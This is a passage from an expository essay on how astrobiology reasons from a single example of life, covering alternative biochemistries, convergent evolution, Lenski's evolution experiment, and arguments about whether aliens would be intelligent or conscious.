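where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross, R is a constant and T is the temperature. Take a reaction with a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole that takes one second at 25 °C. In liquid methane at −179 °C, it would take more than 300 billion years. A reaction with a barrier of 16 kilojoules per mole would take about a second there, but only about a millionth of a second at 25 °C. Compounds that fall apart too easily to be useful to us might be just reactive enough for life in the cold, so silicon's reactivity could become an advantage.

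The argument shows that an alternative could work at a suitable speed, but not that it could support life. Chemists have made chains and cages from silicon, oxygen and carbon, but Cockell points out that these are much less varied than carbon compounds. Nobody has built a network of them that copies itself. Carbon compounds also form in interstellar clouds at 10 to 50 degrees above absolute zero, with help from dust grains and radiation, so extreme cold does not rule out carbon chemistry either. Life on a warm, wet planet would very probably be based on carbon, but this is less certain for life in a methane lake. The case for carbon therefore depends on a planet's initial conditions as well as on natural law.

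Water ranks lower still. Life probably needs a fluid in which molecules can move around and meet often, but that fluid could be another liquid, or perhaps a dense gas. Mariscal mentions ammonia, methane and hydrogen sulphide as possibilities. Whether to expect water in particular depends on a planet's temperature and composition.

### Patterns that do not depend on particular molecules

Some researchers try to avoid these disputes by looking for patterns that could hold whatever life is made of. One kind is a scaling law, in which a quantity y grows as a power of another quantity x:

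y = c × x^β.

When y is proportional to x^β, doubling x multiplies y by 2^β. Biologists have applied this relationship to enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions, by counting how many of an organism's enzymes fall into each of a few broad classes, such as those that transfer a group of atoms from one molecule to another. *Scaling of Protein Function across the Tree of Life* (Gondhalekar, Kempes and McGlynn, 2023) reports that earlier such work found no large differences in β between the main groups of organisms. A shared exponent could indicate a law that does not depend on which enzymes an organism has.

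The three researchers then looked at more specific protein functions in 3,726 bacteria, 220 archaea and 79 single-celled organisms with nuclei. A bacterium with twice as many proteins in total tends to have about 21% more proteins for translating genes (β = 0.27), compared with 60% more in organisms with nuclei (β = 0.68). They conclude that the scaling of protein functions is "less universal than previously thought". This does not refute the result for enzyme classes, which uses different categories, but broad categories can hide differences like these. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) describes a similar problem with metabolic rate, which scales with body mass differently in simple cells, single-celled organisms with nuclei, and animals.

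An exponent shared by every organism on Earth would still come from a single family tree, so to pass Mariscal's test it has to follow from something more general. *Generalized Stoichiometry and Biogeochemistry for Astrobiological Applications* notes that many trends with body size can be derived from a small set of physical and biological constraints. The physical constraints should hold elsewhere, but the biological ones may not. For example, a limit set by the speed of Earth's protein-making machinery would not apply to life with different machinery.

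Assembly theory instead measures how hard a molecule is to build. Its assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object from basic parts, if anything already made can be reused. With letters as parts, "hahahaha" takes three steps ("ha", "haha", "hahahaha"), while "keyboard" takes seven because nothing in it repeats.

*Measuring Molecular Complexity* sets out the theory's central conjecture that each extra step makes a molecule exponentially less likely to form without life. If a non-living process had a 1 in 10 chance of getting each step right, it would complete a particular 15-step sequence once in 10^15 attempts. Finding many copies of such a molecule would suggest that something was making it repeatedly. Chemists can estimate the index with instruments such as mass spectrometers, without working out the molecule's structure. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) calls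 the index the first theoretically proposed molecular biosignature that measurements have validated, and *Searching for Life-As-We-Don't-Know-It* (2026) proposes adapting it to the atmospheres of planets around other stars.

*On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* (2022) challenges the claim that the assembly index is a new and better way to tell living from non-living systems. For the N = 1 problem, the index's novelty matters less than whether a threshold that works on Earth would work elsewhere. *Energy-ordered resource stratification as an agnostic signature of life* points out that every proposed sign of life is inspired by life on Earth and needs some further assumption, and that truly neutral signs may not exist.

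This objection is stronger against using a low assembly index to rule out life than against using a high one to detect it. Researchers can study many laboratory mixtures and meteorites to learn how complex molecules can become without life. But to learn how simple the molecules of living things can be, they have only samples descended from LUCA, so a low index on another planet would be poor evidence that nothing lives there.

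## Repeated evolution on Earth as a substitute for further examples

Biologists can also look for general patterns by comparing separate branches of Earth's single tree of life. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, both have flippers, although both descend from animals that walked on land. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar features. Allard and Kumar, in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, describe it as widespread throughout the tree of life.

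Resemblances like this are poor evidence of common ancestry, but they may be good evidence about life elsewhere. If each lineage is a separate trial, a feature that evolved many times is probably not an accident. Suppose 100 lineages each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of evolving some feature. The probability that five or more would evolve it is only about 7 in 100 million, so if five did, the chance for each lineage was almost certainly higher than 1 in 1,000. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, explain that for people who reason this way, there is no N = 1 problem, because the history of life has already repeated the experiment.

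### Gould and Conway Morris

Stephen Jay Gould took the opposite view in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to an early point and replaying it. His main example was the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, when most of the major animal body plans appeared alongside many strange ones that died out. Gould thought that no biologist could have picked the survivors in advance from how complex, specialized or common they were. If survival was largely luck, a second run would have kept a different set of animals, and all later animals would have evolved from those.

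Palaeontologists have since classified many of the strange fossils as early relatives of living groups. This seems to weaken Gould's case, but Powell and Mariscal point out that it doesn't help his opponents. To show that the same body plans would survive again, his opponents need the survivors to have outcompeted a wide range of others, which couldn't have happened if only a few body plans ever existed.

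Gould's view allowed for some repeated evolution. He accepted that physical laws limit the general forms of organisms, and he would probably have agreed that fast swimmers tend to be streamlined everywhere. But he claimed that these limits are very loose, and that accidents of history settle most of the details that interest biologists.

In *Evolution*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010) argues that evolution has surprisingly few workable options and repeatedly produces the same ones. His best examples come from very distantly related organisms. Bacteria and archaea separately evolved rotating tails for swimming and ways of living in very salty or very hot water. Insects detect smells with proteins that have the same overall shape as the light-detecting proteins in animal eyes but evolved separately.

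Conway Morris also argues that major steps in evolution look less improbable once we know what came before them. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals. Sodium channels, which help nerves fire, evolved separately in animals, bacteria and other single-celled organisms. He concludes that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability".

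The evidence from sodium channels supports him better than the evidence from sponges does. If animals evolved nerves easily because they had inherited the right proteins, nerves were likely to evolve on Earth but may be unlikely to evolve on a planet where organisms inherited different proteins.

### Eyes and flight

Image-forming eyes are probably the best natural example of convergence. Camera-type eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a light-sensitive layer, evolved separately in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods and the group that includes jellyfish. Some single-celled organisms also have a version. Our existence may have required our ancestors to have eyes, but it did not require squid to have them, so it does not by itself explain why squid eyes evolved.

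But these eyes did not evolve completely independently. A gene called Pax-6 starts eye development in animals as different as flies and humans, and their common ancestor probably already had light-sensitive cells. Powell and Mariscal reply that Pax-6 does not determine the arrangement of lens and retina that makes the eyes similar. They accept that the light-sensitive cells may be a more serious problem. If those cells evolved only once, the repeated evolution of eyes shows what tends to happen once such cells exist, but not how likely the cells were to evolve.

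About 70 lineages with simple eyespots have never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. This is weaker support than it seems for Gould's claim that a replay would not produce the same outcome at all. If each of 100 lineages has an independent 5% chance of evolving a lens, most will fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Flight is a less clear case. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings have different structures and work differently in the air. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) ask in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* whether such wings are the same adaptation or different ways of doing the same job. The answer depends on how much detail we include in the comparison.

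Flight also evolved repeatedly within the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes birds. Conway Morris counts at least two origins and perhaps four. He finds this unsurprising, since theropods already walked on two legs and had feathers or similar coverings. But that also makes these origins weak evidence about animals that start with different bodies. He replies that theropod-like bodies evolved more than once too, citing *Effigia*, an earlier reptile that looked much like some dinosaurs. *Effigia* was still a four-limbed vertebrate, though, so this example may also be weak evidence about animals that don't start with a vertebrate body.

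Lists of features that evolved repeatedly also leave out cases where a feature would have been useful but did not evolve. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, but Blount and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many other predators could have benefited from them and never evolved them. Animals with no close equivalent, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus, are just as easy to list.

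### Lenski's twelve populations

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers know how many trials they started. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze a sample every 500 generations and can revive it later. By 2021, the experiment had passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

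The populations have changed in similar ways. All twelve grow faster than the ancestor, have larger cells, and have lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. The same genes have often mutated in different populations, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. Half of the populations have evolved much higher mutation rates.

The largest difference concerns citrate, the compound that makes lemons sour. The flasks contain a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which they originally could not eat because *E. coli* normally cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how one flask turned unusually cloudy in January 2003. The researchers suspected contamination, threw the population away and restarted it from a frozen sample. Within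 three weeks it was cloudy again, because the bacteria had begun to eat citrate.

The frozen samples showed when this had started. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that citrate-eaters made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500. They rose to 19% over the next 1,000 generations, almost vanished by generation 33,000, and then took over within about 120 generations. When Blount and colleagues reviewed the experiment in 2018, after more than 65,000 generations, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability.

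### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

Citrate use might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. If the second explanation was right, bacteria from later samples should evolve the ability more easily than bacteria from earlier ones.

Blount and his colleagues tested this by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and letting them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. If each ancestral cell had had even a 4 in 10 trillion chance of evolving citrate use, he would have had about a 97% chance of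 finding at least one citrate-eater among them.

When he and his colleagues sequenced the bacteria's DNA, they found that a cell had accidentally duplicated a stretch of it, placing an unused gene for importing citrate next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. At least two earlier mutations had probably made this change more likely or more effective.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) helps explain the delay. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but bacteria rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any citrate-eaters. Some of the changes that improved glucose use then made citrate use harmful. It became beneficial again only after further mutations, by which time competition over glucose had slowed.

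Conway Morris accepts that the evolution of citrate use depended on earlier mutations, but calls this dependence "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability by picking up genes from other bacteria. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that the result reflects Lenski's choice of strain, which lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if he had started with another common laboratory strain.

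If they are right, citrate use is not inherently hard to evolve, but this does little to refute Gould. It would mean that one gene, lost before the experiment began, made the difference between twelve quick successes and one success after 31,000 generations. Conway Morris has a stronger case when he considers evolution outside the experiment. Whether a particular population evolves an ability can depend on accidents, even if some organism is almost certain to evolve it.

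Other experiments have found both repetition and dependence on history. In one, researchers took bacteria from all twelve of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and gave them maltose instead of glucose. At first the bacteria differed greatly in how well they grew, but after another 1,000 generations they had become much more alike. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and concluded that selection is less able to produce the same result in populations that have been evolving separately for longer. Among wild species, too, comparisons show that close relatives are more likely to evolve in the same way. Life on another planet would be less closely related to us than anything in these studies.

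### How many independent trials the repeats are worth

The main objection to using convergence as a substitute for further examples is that Earth's lineages are not independent trials, because they share ancestors, genes and a planet. Similarly, a pollster learns much less about a country by interviewing 70 members of one family than by interviewing 70 strangers.

A simple model shows how much less. Suppose that we want to know the average chance, m, that a lineage evolves some feature on planets with complex life. On any one planet, the lineages share a history that gives each of them the same chance, q, but q varies from planet to planet. The correlation between the outcomes of two lineages on the same planet is then

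ρ = variance of q ÷ (m(1 − m)).

If q is the same everywhere, ρ is 0 and the lineages can be treated as independent. If the shared history fully determines the outcome, so that q is always 0 or 1, ρ is 1.

We can estimate m from the share of n lineages that evolved the feature. The variance of this estimate, which measures how far it is likely to be from the truth, is

(m(1 − m) ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

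With N lineages from N different planets, the variance would be m(1 − m) ÷ N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent cases that the n lineages are worth:

N = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, N approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Lineages on one planet | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 70 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
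| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the early history of half of all planets with complex life gives each lineage a 90% chance of evolving some feature, and that on the other half the chance is 10%. Then m is 0.5, the variance of q is 0.16, and ρ is 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64. Seventy lineages on Earth are worth

70 ÷ (1 + 69 × 0.64) ≈ 1.55

independent cases. If about 63 of the 70 had evolved the feature, we could be practically certain that Earth is one of the 90% planets. But we would have seen only one planet, so we would still know very little about how many others are like it.

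In the model, every pair of lineages is equally similar, which is unrealistic. Insects evolved ears with a vibrating membrane more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a similar ear using very different genes. If the correlation ρ among the insects is 0.5, 20 insect origins count as 1.90 independent cases, and another 20 would raise this only to 1.95. The vertebrate ear could add up to one full case.

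Nobody can measure ρ for planets in general, because that would require lineages from several planets. Biologists can measure how much more alike close relatives are than distant ones, but they can't observe the effect of anything all life on Earth shares. To argue that ρ is small, they need a reason to think a feature doesn't depend on that shared history, such as an explanation from physics. Convergence can therefore support the kind of argument Mariscal calls universal biology but can't replace it.

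### Which repeats count beyond Earth

Powell and Mariscal distinguish true convergence from what they call "Gouldian repetition", in which lineages evolve alike because they inherited the same developmental process, which could easily have been different. For example, sticklebacks in isolated lakes have repeatedly lost the armour around their pelvic fins by switching off the same gene. Sticklebacks in another lake might well evolve the same way, but we can't infer from this how animals without that gene would evolve.

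Biologists judge each case of repeated evolution by its independence, scope and specificity. A case is more independent when the lineages rely less on the same inherited genes and patterns of development. Biologists can test this by disabling a gene to see what it does, or estimate it roughly from how distantly the lineages are related. The estimate can be wrong because distant relatives sometimes reuse the same ancient genes.

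The scope of a repeatedly evolved trait is how common the conditions it needs are, and it depends on the rarest of them. Spiders and insects have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but this can happen only where there are ants. Tubes that carry water through a body have evolved far fewer times, but they are better evidence about other planets because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

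Specificity is how much detail the claim includes. The claim that organisms elsewhere will keep their temperature within workable limits is very likely to be true, but it rules out almost nothing. A claim that they will have blubber is more informative and much less likely to be right. Image-forming eyes do well on all three tests because they are fairly specific, evolved in very distantly related groups, and depend on light and the laws of optics. Powell and Mariscal still do not consider them decisive evidence, because nobody can rule out a hidden shared cause without examples of life from another planet.

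### Functions and bodies

The biologist George McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa will be streamlined and look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Streamlining is a reasonable prediction because it reduces drag in water, and squid, fish and dolphins all have that shape. But squid otherwise look little like sharks. The closer resemblance between dolphins and ichthyosaurs has appeared only among vertebrates, so it is a poor guide to swimmers on Europa.

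In general, the objection about shared ancestry weakens claims about what organisms look like more than claims about what they can do. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside wood, break in and pull them out, but woodpeckers use a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. They evolved different tools even though both are vertebrates on the same planet. New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats, has flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground.

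If another planet has light and large, active organisms, we can reasonably expect some of them to form images of their surroundings. If some of them swim fast, they will probably be streamlined. The record of convergence does not justify expecting them to have backbones, four limbs or two eyes. Mariscal makes a similar distinction in his chapter in Dick's edited volume, where he prefers claims like "eggs must be spheroid" to claims like "robin's eggs must be blue".

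These expectations also depend on complex life having already evolved. Most of the well-known cases come from animals and plants, so they don't show how often complex life evolves. The similarities between bacteria and archaea are better evidence about simple life, because the two groups separated soon after LUCA. But both inherited LUCA's genetic code and many of its proteins, so even these similarities can't show how life would evolve from a separate origin.

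## Intelligence and consciousness beyond Earth

Intelligence consists of abilities such as solving problems, planning and communicating. A creature is conscious if being that creature feels like something. A newborn baby can solve very few problems but presumably feels pain. Chess programs can beat every human player, yet few people think these programs feel anything. Evidence that aliens are intelligent would therefore not establish whether they are conscious.

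Earth provides much better evidence about intelligence than about consciousness. Biologists can compare how well many species solve problems, but each of us has direct knowledge of only one case of consciousness, our own.

### Many problem solvers, one technology

Chimpanzees fish for termites with plant stems they have trimmed. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull out grubs, and some octopuses carry coconut shells across the sea floor to hide in later. Apes and crows last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Their last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system.

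The octopus is the most valuable of these three cases because it is the most independent. It has roughly 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms. But octopuses probably inherited neurons from the same ancestor we did. The cases suggest that some animals with neurons will become good problem solvers, but they don't show how often anything like a neuron evolves.

Only one species has built a radio telescope. In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans are the product of a long chain of particular circumstances, so we should not expect anything like them to evolve elsewhere. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later pointed out that eyes had evolved at least 40 times, but only one of perhaps 50 billion species had developed the kind of intelligence that leads to civilization.

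Mayr's figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of 50 billion species had an independent 1 in 50 billion chance of developing technology, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000,000,000)^50,000,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A tiny chance for each species is therefore compatible with a good chance for each planet. But we can't conclude that a planet like Earth has a 63% chance of producing technology, because we could only make this count on a planet where some species had succeeded. If the chance for each species were a million times smaller, about one in a million planets like Earth would produce technology, and biologists on those planets would almost always count one success, as Mayr did.

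The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to Mayr in 1995 that aliens need not follow the route that led to humans. Each route to intelligence may be improbable, but there may be so many that the total probability is substantial. This is a good answer to George Gaylord Simpson's argument about humans in particular. Crows and octopuses support it for problem solving, but no second route to technology is known.

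The absence of a second technological species on Earth also tells us little about how often such species evolve, because the first appeared so recently. Suppose that on a planet with animals like apes and crows, a technological species arises on average once every 10 million years. People have farmed for only about 10,000 years, so the chance that a second species would have arisen in that time is about 1 in 1,000. The long wait before the first is more informative, and it is the evidence behind the hard-steps model.

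Technology may also require a combination of traits that rarely occur together. Dolphins have large brains but no hands. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms, but most live for only a year or two, do not learn from their parents and live under water, where they cannot make fire. If the necessary combination is rare everywhere, clever animals could be common on planets with complex life while technology is extremely rare.

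The number of lineages we count as intelligent also depends on the tests we use. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, criticizes the habit of judging animals, machines and aliens by human standards, which she calls "conceptual speciesism". Tool use impresses us partly because we use tools, and we could easily overlook an ability that humans lack.

### The problem of other minds

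We can watch a crow make a tool, but we can't observe what the crow feels, if anything. What philosophers call the problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can know that others have thoughts and feelings. It applies to other humans as well as to aliens.

In 1865, John Stuart Mill gave the traditional answer to how we know that other people have minds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*. He argued that other people have bodies like his, and he knew that his own feelings depended on having such a body. They also behave in the ways his feelings caused him to behave. He concluded by analogy that they probably have feelings too.

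Critics object that this argument generalizes from one instance. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who compares it to finding a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. A. J. Ayer replied that each of us has observed the connection between feelings and behaviour many times. But all of those observations come from the same mind. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, compares this to drawing balls from one urn to learn what is in another. If the urns are unrelated, drawing more balls from the first doesn't help.

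Having only one example is a worse problem for consciousness than for life. Biologists can all examine the same example of life and check one another's work, but each person can examine only their own consciousness.

Benham replies that an analogy depends on the number of relevant similarities, not the number of cases. Other people have brains like mine, so my own case may be enough to generalise from, just as a chemist can learn about gold from an experiment on a single lump. The philosopher Alec Hyslop makes the same sort of inference more explicit. He warns that similar behaviour can have different causes, but argues that similar causes should have similar effects, so a brain state like mine should produce a feeling like mine.

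Neither reply works well for an alien. Hyslop's argument doesn't apply if the alien has nothing like a human brain. Benham's requires us to know which similarities are relevant, and an alien might share our behaviour but none of our anatomy.

Many philosophers now prefer an argument from best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe, and we can believe in other minds for the same reason. Robert Pargetter, who defended this argument in 1984, considered rival explanations of other people's behaviour, such as God moving people like puppets, and found these implausible. Supporters also apply the argument to species that behave quite differently from us.

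The argument from best explanation works better than analogy for aliens, but mainly as an argument that they are intelligent. If an alien avoids a trap that caught it last year, the best explanation is that it remembers the trap. This doesn't show that remembering feels like anything to the alien, because stored information could guide its behaviour without being felt. Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that even with other people, behaviour is not enough evidence without what each of us knows from our own case. We believe that the feeling of pain makes people cry out partly because we have felt pain and cried out ourselves. The argument from best explanation therefore still needs some support from analogy, which is weakest for aliens.

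### What shared ancestry adds

Sober's solution is to look for a connection between the urns. A person with a belly button can infer that other people have one, but a person with a purple bow tie shouldn't infer that other people own one. Both inferences start from one observed person, so the difference must come from background knowledge.

For minds, common ancestry can provide the connection. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both cry out and pull away when something injures them. Pain causes this in humans, while in chimpanzees the cause could be pain or some mechanism that involves no feeling. If both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, pain needs to have evolved only once to explain it in both. If chimpanzees have a different mechanism, at least two changes are needed. Sober shows that, given some modest assumptions about inheritance, this simpler explanation also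 has the higher likelihood:

P(humans feel pain, given that chimpanzees do) > P(humans feel pain, given that chimpanzees have the other mechanism).

My pain is therefore some evidence that chimpanzees feel pain, although the inequality does not tell us how strong that evidence is. The evidence is usually weaker for more distantly related species, because in Sober's model the correlation between two species is the product of the correlations along the branches that connect them. To illustrate with an invented rate, suppose the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 for every 100 million years along a branch. The dates in the table are approximate.

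| Compared with humans | Lineages split, millions of years ago | Total branch length, millions of years | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6 | 12 | 0.99 |
| Crow | 320 | 640 | 0.51 |
| Octopus | 560 | 1,120 | 0.31 |
| Alien from a separate origin of life | Never connected | None | 0 |

Sober concludes that shared ancestry gives us no reason to extrapolate from our own minds to alien minds, and he suspects that nothing else does either. We would have to study them entirely from the outside, as we study anything else whose workings we can't see.

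He allows that other common causes can connect two individuals. If influenza is spreading through a town, one resident's illness is evidence about another's even if they are unrelated. Natural selection might similarly connect us with aliens if it tends to produce pain wherever animals have to avoid injury. But to rely on this, we would need to know that selection favours the feeling of pain, not just any means of avoiding injury.

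### The octopus as a test case

Sober describes two situations in which a shared ancestor stops being useful, and both apply to octopus problem solving. The first is when a behaviour evolved separately. Octopuses probably did not inherit problem solving from the ancestor they share with us, since clams and snails, which are also molluscs, are not known for it. The second is when the physical mechanisms differ. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, note that molluscs and vertebrates use different, though overlapping, sets of signalling molecules. Mollusc neurons also often have branches that both receive and send signals, while vertebrate neurons usually have separate branches for each.

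We therefore can't use our own experience of solving a puzzle to infer that an octopus experiences anything when it solves one. Pain may be different, since avoiding injury is probably a much older behaviour than solving puzzles.

Many people have become convinced that octopuses are conscious, a change the AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). In 2021, Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the UK government using eight neurological and behavioural criteria for sentience, the capacity to feel. They had high confidence that octopuses meet seven of them, and a 2022 law recognized octopuses as sentient. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote that after ten years of watching octopuses, he had no real doubt that they are conscious. He was impressed by their close attention to new objects, their apparent moods and their habit of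 throwing things at one another. Nicholas Humphrey is unconvinced, because octopuses do not seem to regard each other as selves.

Criteria like Birch's are a sensible way to combine evidence about animals, but they ultimately depend on humans, the only species that can tell us what it feels. They are more reliable for an octopus, whose nervous system shares some features with ours, than they would be for an alien. An alien that failed most of them might be unconscious, or it might be conscious in a body that works differently.

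### Why sophisticated aliens might be conscious

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, offer an argument that requires neither shared ancestry nor a theory of consciousness. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. These terms refer only to patterns of behaviour, so they do not assume that the species feels anything. The argument has three premises:

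1. Behaviourally sophisticated species have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
2. We should assume by default that humans are not specially privileged among these species in being conscious.
3. If some of these species are conscious and others are not, there should be some important difference between them.

They conclude that we should assume any behaviourally sophisticated alien is conscious unless we have a specific reason to doubt it.

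The number in the first premise amounts to about one species per billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel consider it extremely cautious, because in one survey the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy. But a survey of opinions is weak evidence about something nobody has observed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whom they cite for the survey, argue that intelligent life is rare. If we are alone, we can still use the argument to decide what to believe about a hypothetical alien, but it can't rely on a thousand real species.

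The second premise depends on what counts as special, since improbability alone proves nothing. Schwitzgebel and Pober think being the only conscious species would be striking, as a royal flush is. Consciousness matters to people, who would be dismayed to learn that they will never be conscious again but not that they will never again weigh exactly what they weigh now.

Pober and Schwitzgebel apply the premise only where we have no evidence that we are special. We know that humans are unusual among things that contain carbon, since lumps of coal are not conscious, but we don't know that humans are unusual among behaviourally sophisticated species. Even if the premise is right, it excludes only theories on which very few of these species are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if 2% of them were, but less so if 20% were.

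The third premise extends the conclusion to nearly all sophisticated aliens. We would have reason to doubt that a species was conscious if it could not learn flexibly or represent itself, or if its members were solid wood inside. Without such a reason, it would be arbitrary to suppose that one species feels and another doesn't.

A critic could answer that biology is the important difference. Ned Block, Rosa Cao and Godfrey-Smith have argued that a silicon chip could not exactly replace a neuron, because a neuron's activity depends on blood flow, diffusing gases and thousands of channels in its membrane. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree, but reply that this shows at most that *humanlike* consciousness needs humanlike biology. A creature with different biology might have a different kind of consciousness. Their reply is fair, but it only leaves that possibility open. Nobody knows which features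 of a brain produce consciousness, so we can't say whether an alien would have them.

Schwitzgebel and Pober extend their argument to simpler aliens. For example, if you think fish are conscious, you should by default think the same of aliens about as sophisticated as fish. They make an exception for machines built to imitate us, because the imitation can explain why such machines seem conscious.

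### Could only a conscious being ask?

*Anthropic bias and the basis of consciousness* (2020) raises the main objection to the second premise, applying a version of Carter's argument about life to minds. Every conscious observer will be made of a material that can support consciousness, even if few materials can, so we can't infer from our own case that most materials can.

Suppose there are a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, and you think it equally likely that all of them are conscious or that only one is. If humans are a random draw from the thousand, the probability of finding that we are conscious is 1 on the first theory and 1 in 1,000 on the second. The Bayes factor is 1,000 in favour of the first theory, and the probability that only one species is conscious falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If humans are instead a random draw from the *conscious* species, we were certain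 to find that we are conscious on either theory, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the probability that only one species is conscious stays at 50%.

Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can define an observer by its behaviour. Unconscious species would then count as observers, and humans could be a random draw from all thousand species. But this definition doesn't show that we could have found ourselves in an unconscious species, because there would be nothing it was like to be any of its members, even if they included astronomers and philosophers.

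*Anthropic bias and the basis of consciousness* also points out that an unconscious system organized like a human brain would still believe it was conscious. If all thousand species were organized like this, their philosophers could all make the Copernican argument, whether every species was conscious or only one was. A species making the argument is therefore no evidence that consciousness is common.

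In an earlier version, *The Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2020) tried to avoid the objection by imagining another conscious species, the Unbiased Observers, who secretly watch the thousand others. They would see nothing about Earth to suggest that, of the thousand, only humans were conscious. If only humans were, the Observers would have to regard us as a one-in-a-thousand exception.

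The Unbiased Observers resemble Neal's star-beings, who would have existed whether or not humans did. But unlike the star-beings, who can see that Earth has life, the Unbiased Observers can't see which species are conscious. If they knew that only one of the thousand species was conscious, they would expect one to be lucky, as people expect a lottery to have a winner. The story shows that our luck would be real, but it doesn't show that this luck would be evidence against the theory.

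Treating ourselves as even more typical would not fix the argument, since *The Noonday Argument* shows that this can lead to solipsism. The third premise is more persuasive because it does not depend on luck. If an alien remembers, plans and talks about its own states, and we know of no relevant difference between it and us, we have some reason to treat it as conscious. We would lose that reason if scientists discovered that consciousness depends on something the alien lacks.

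### Shanahan's white cube

Shanahan imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon. It has an unusual pattern of heat, and aliens evidently made it, but it doesn't do anything. He asks whether there is consciousness inside it.

None of the arguments applies while the cube is inert, because they all depend on some behaviour or a familiar kind of body. In Shanahan's story, scientists then discover that the heat comes from computation. One process simulates a world of objects, and another controls one of those objects, much as an animal controls its body. Engineers add their own object to the simulated world and use it to interact with the agent.

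Shanahan calls this "engineering an encounter". With an octopus, it requires only a wetsuit and scuba gear. An encounter lets people see what the agent approaches, what it avoids and how it responds when they interfere. These observations would be good evidence of intelligence, but they wouldn't prove that the agent is conscious. They might not even be enough to apply Schwitzgebel and Pober's default, because a lone agent could pursue complex goals without communicating or cooperating with anyone.

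Shanahan follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words for sensations get their meaning from what people can observe and discuss together. He does not think there is a hidden fact that the encounter might fail to reveal. On this view, people would decide whether to call the agent conscious after spending time with it, studying how it works and debating the question, and they might never agree. If its behaviour remained completely unintelligible to humans, Shanahan thinks the language of consciousness would not apply to it.

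His approach is a practical way to investigate an unfamiliar creature, and it describes fairly well how opinion about octopuses changed. It is much harder to accept that there would be no fact about what an unintelligible creature feels. A more intelligent species might understand the agent in the cube even if humans could not, and whether the agent is in pain should not depend on which species found it.

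## What a second example would show and why it is hard to confirm

Spiegel and Turner point out that a second, independent origin of life would be free of the selection effect Carter described, because we could exist without it. Evidence of it could be found on Mars, on a planet around another star, or on Earth, in an organism unrelated to all other known life.

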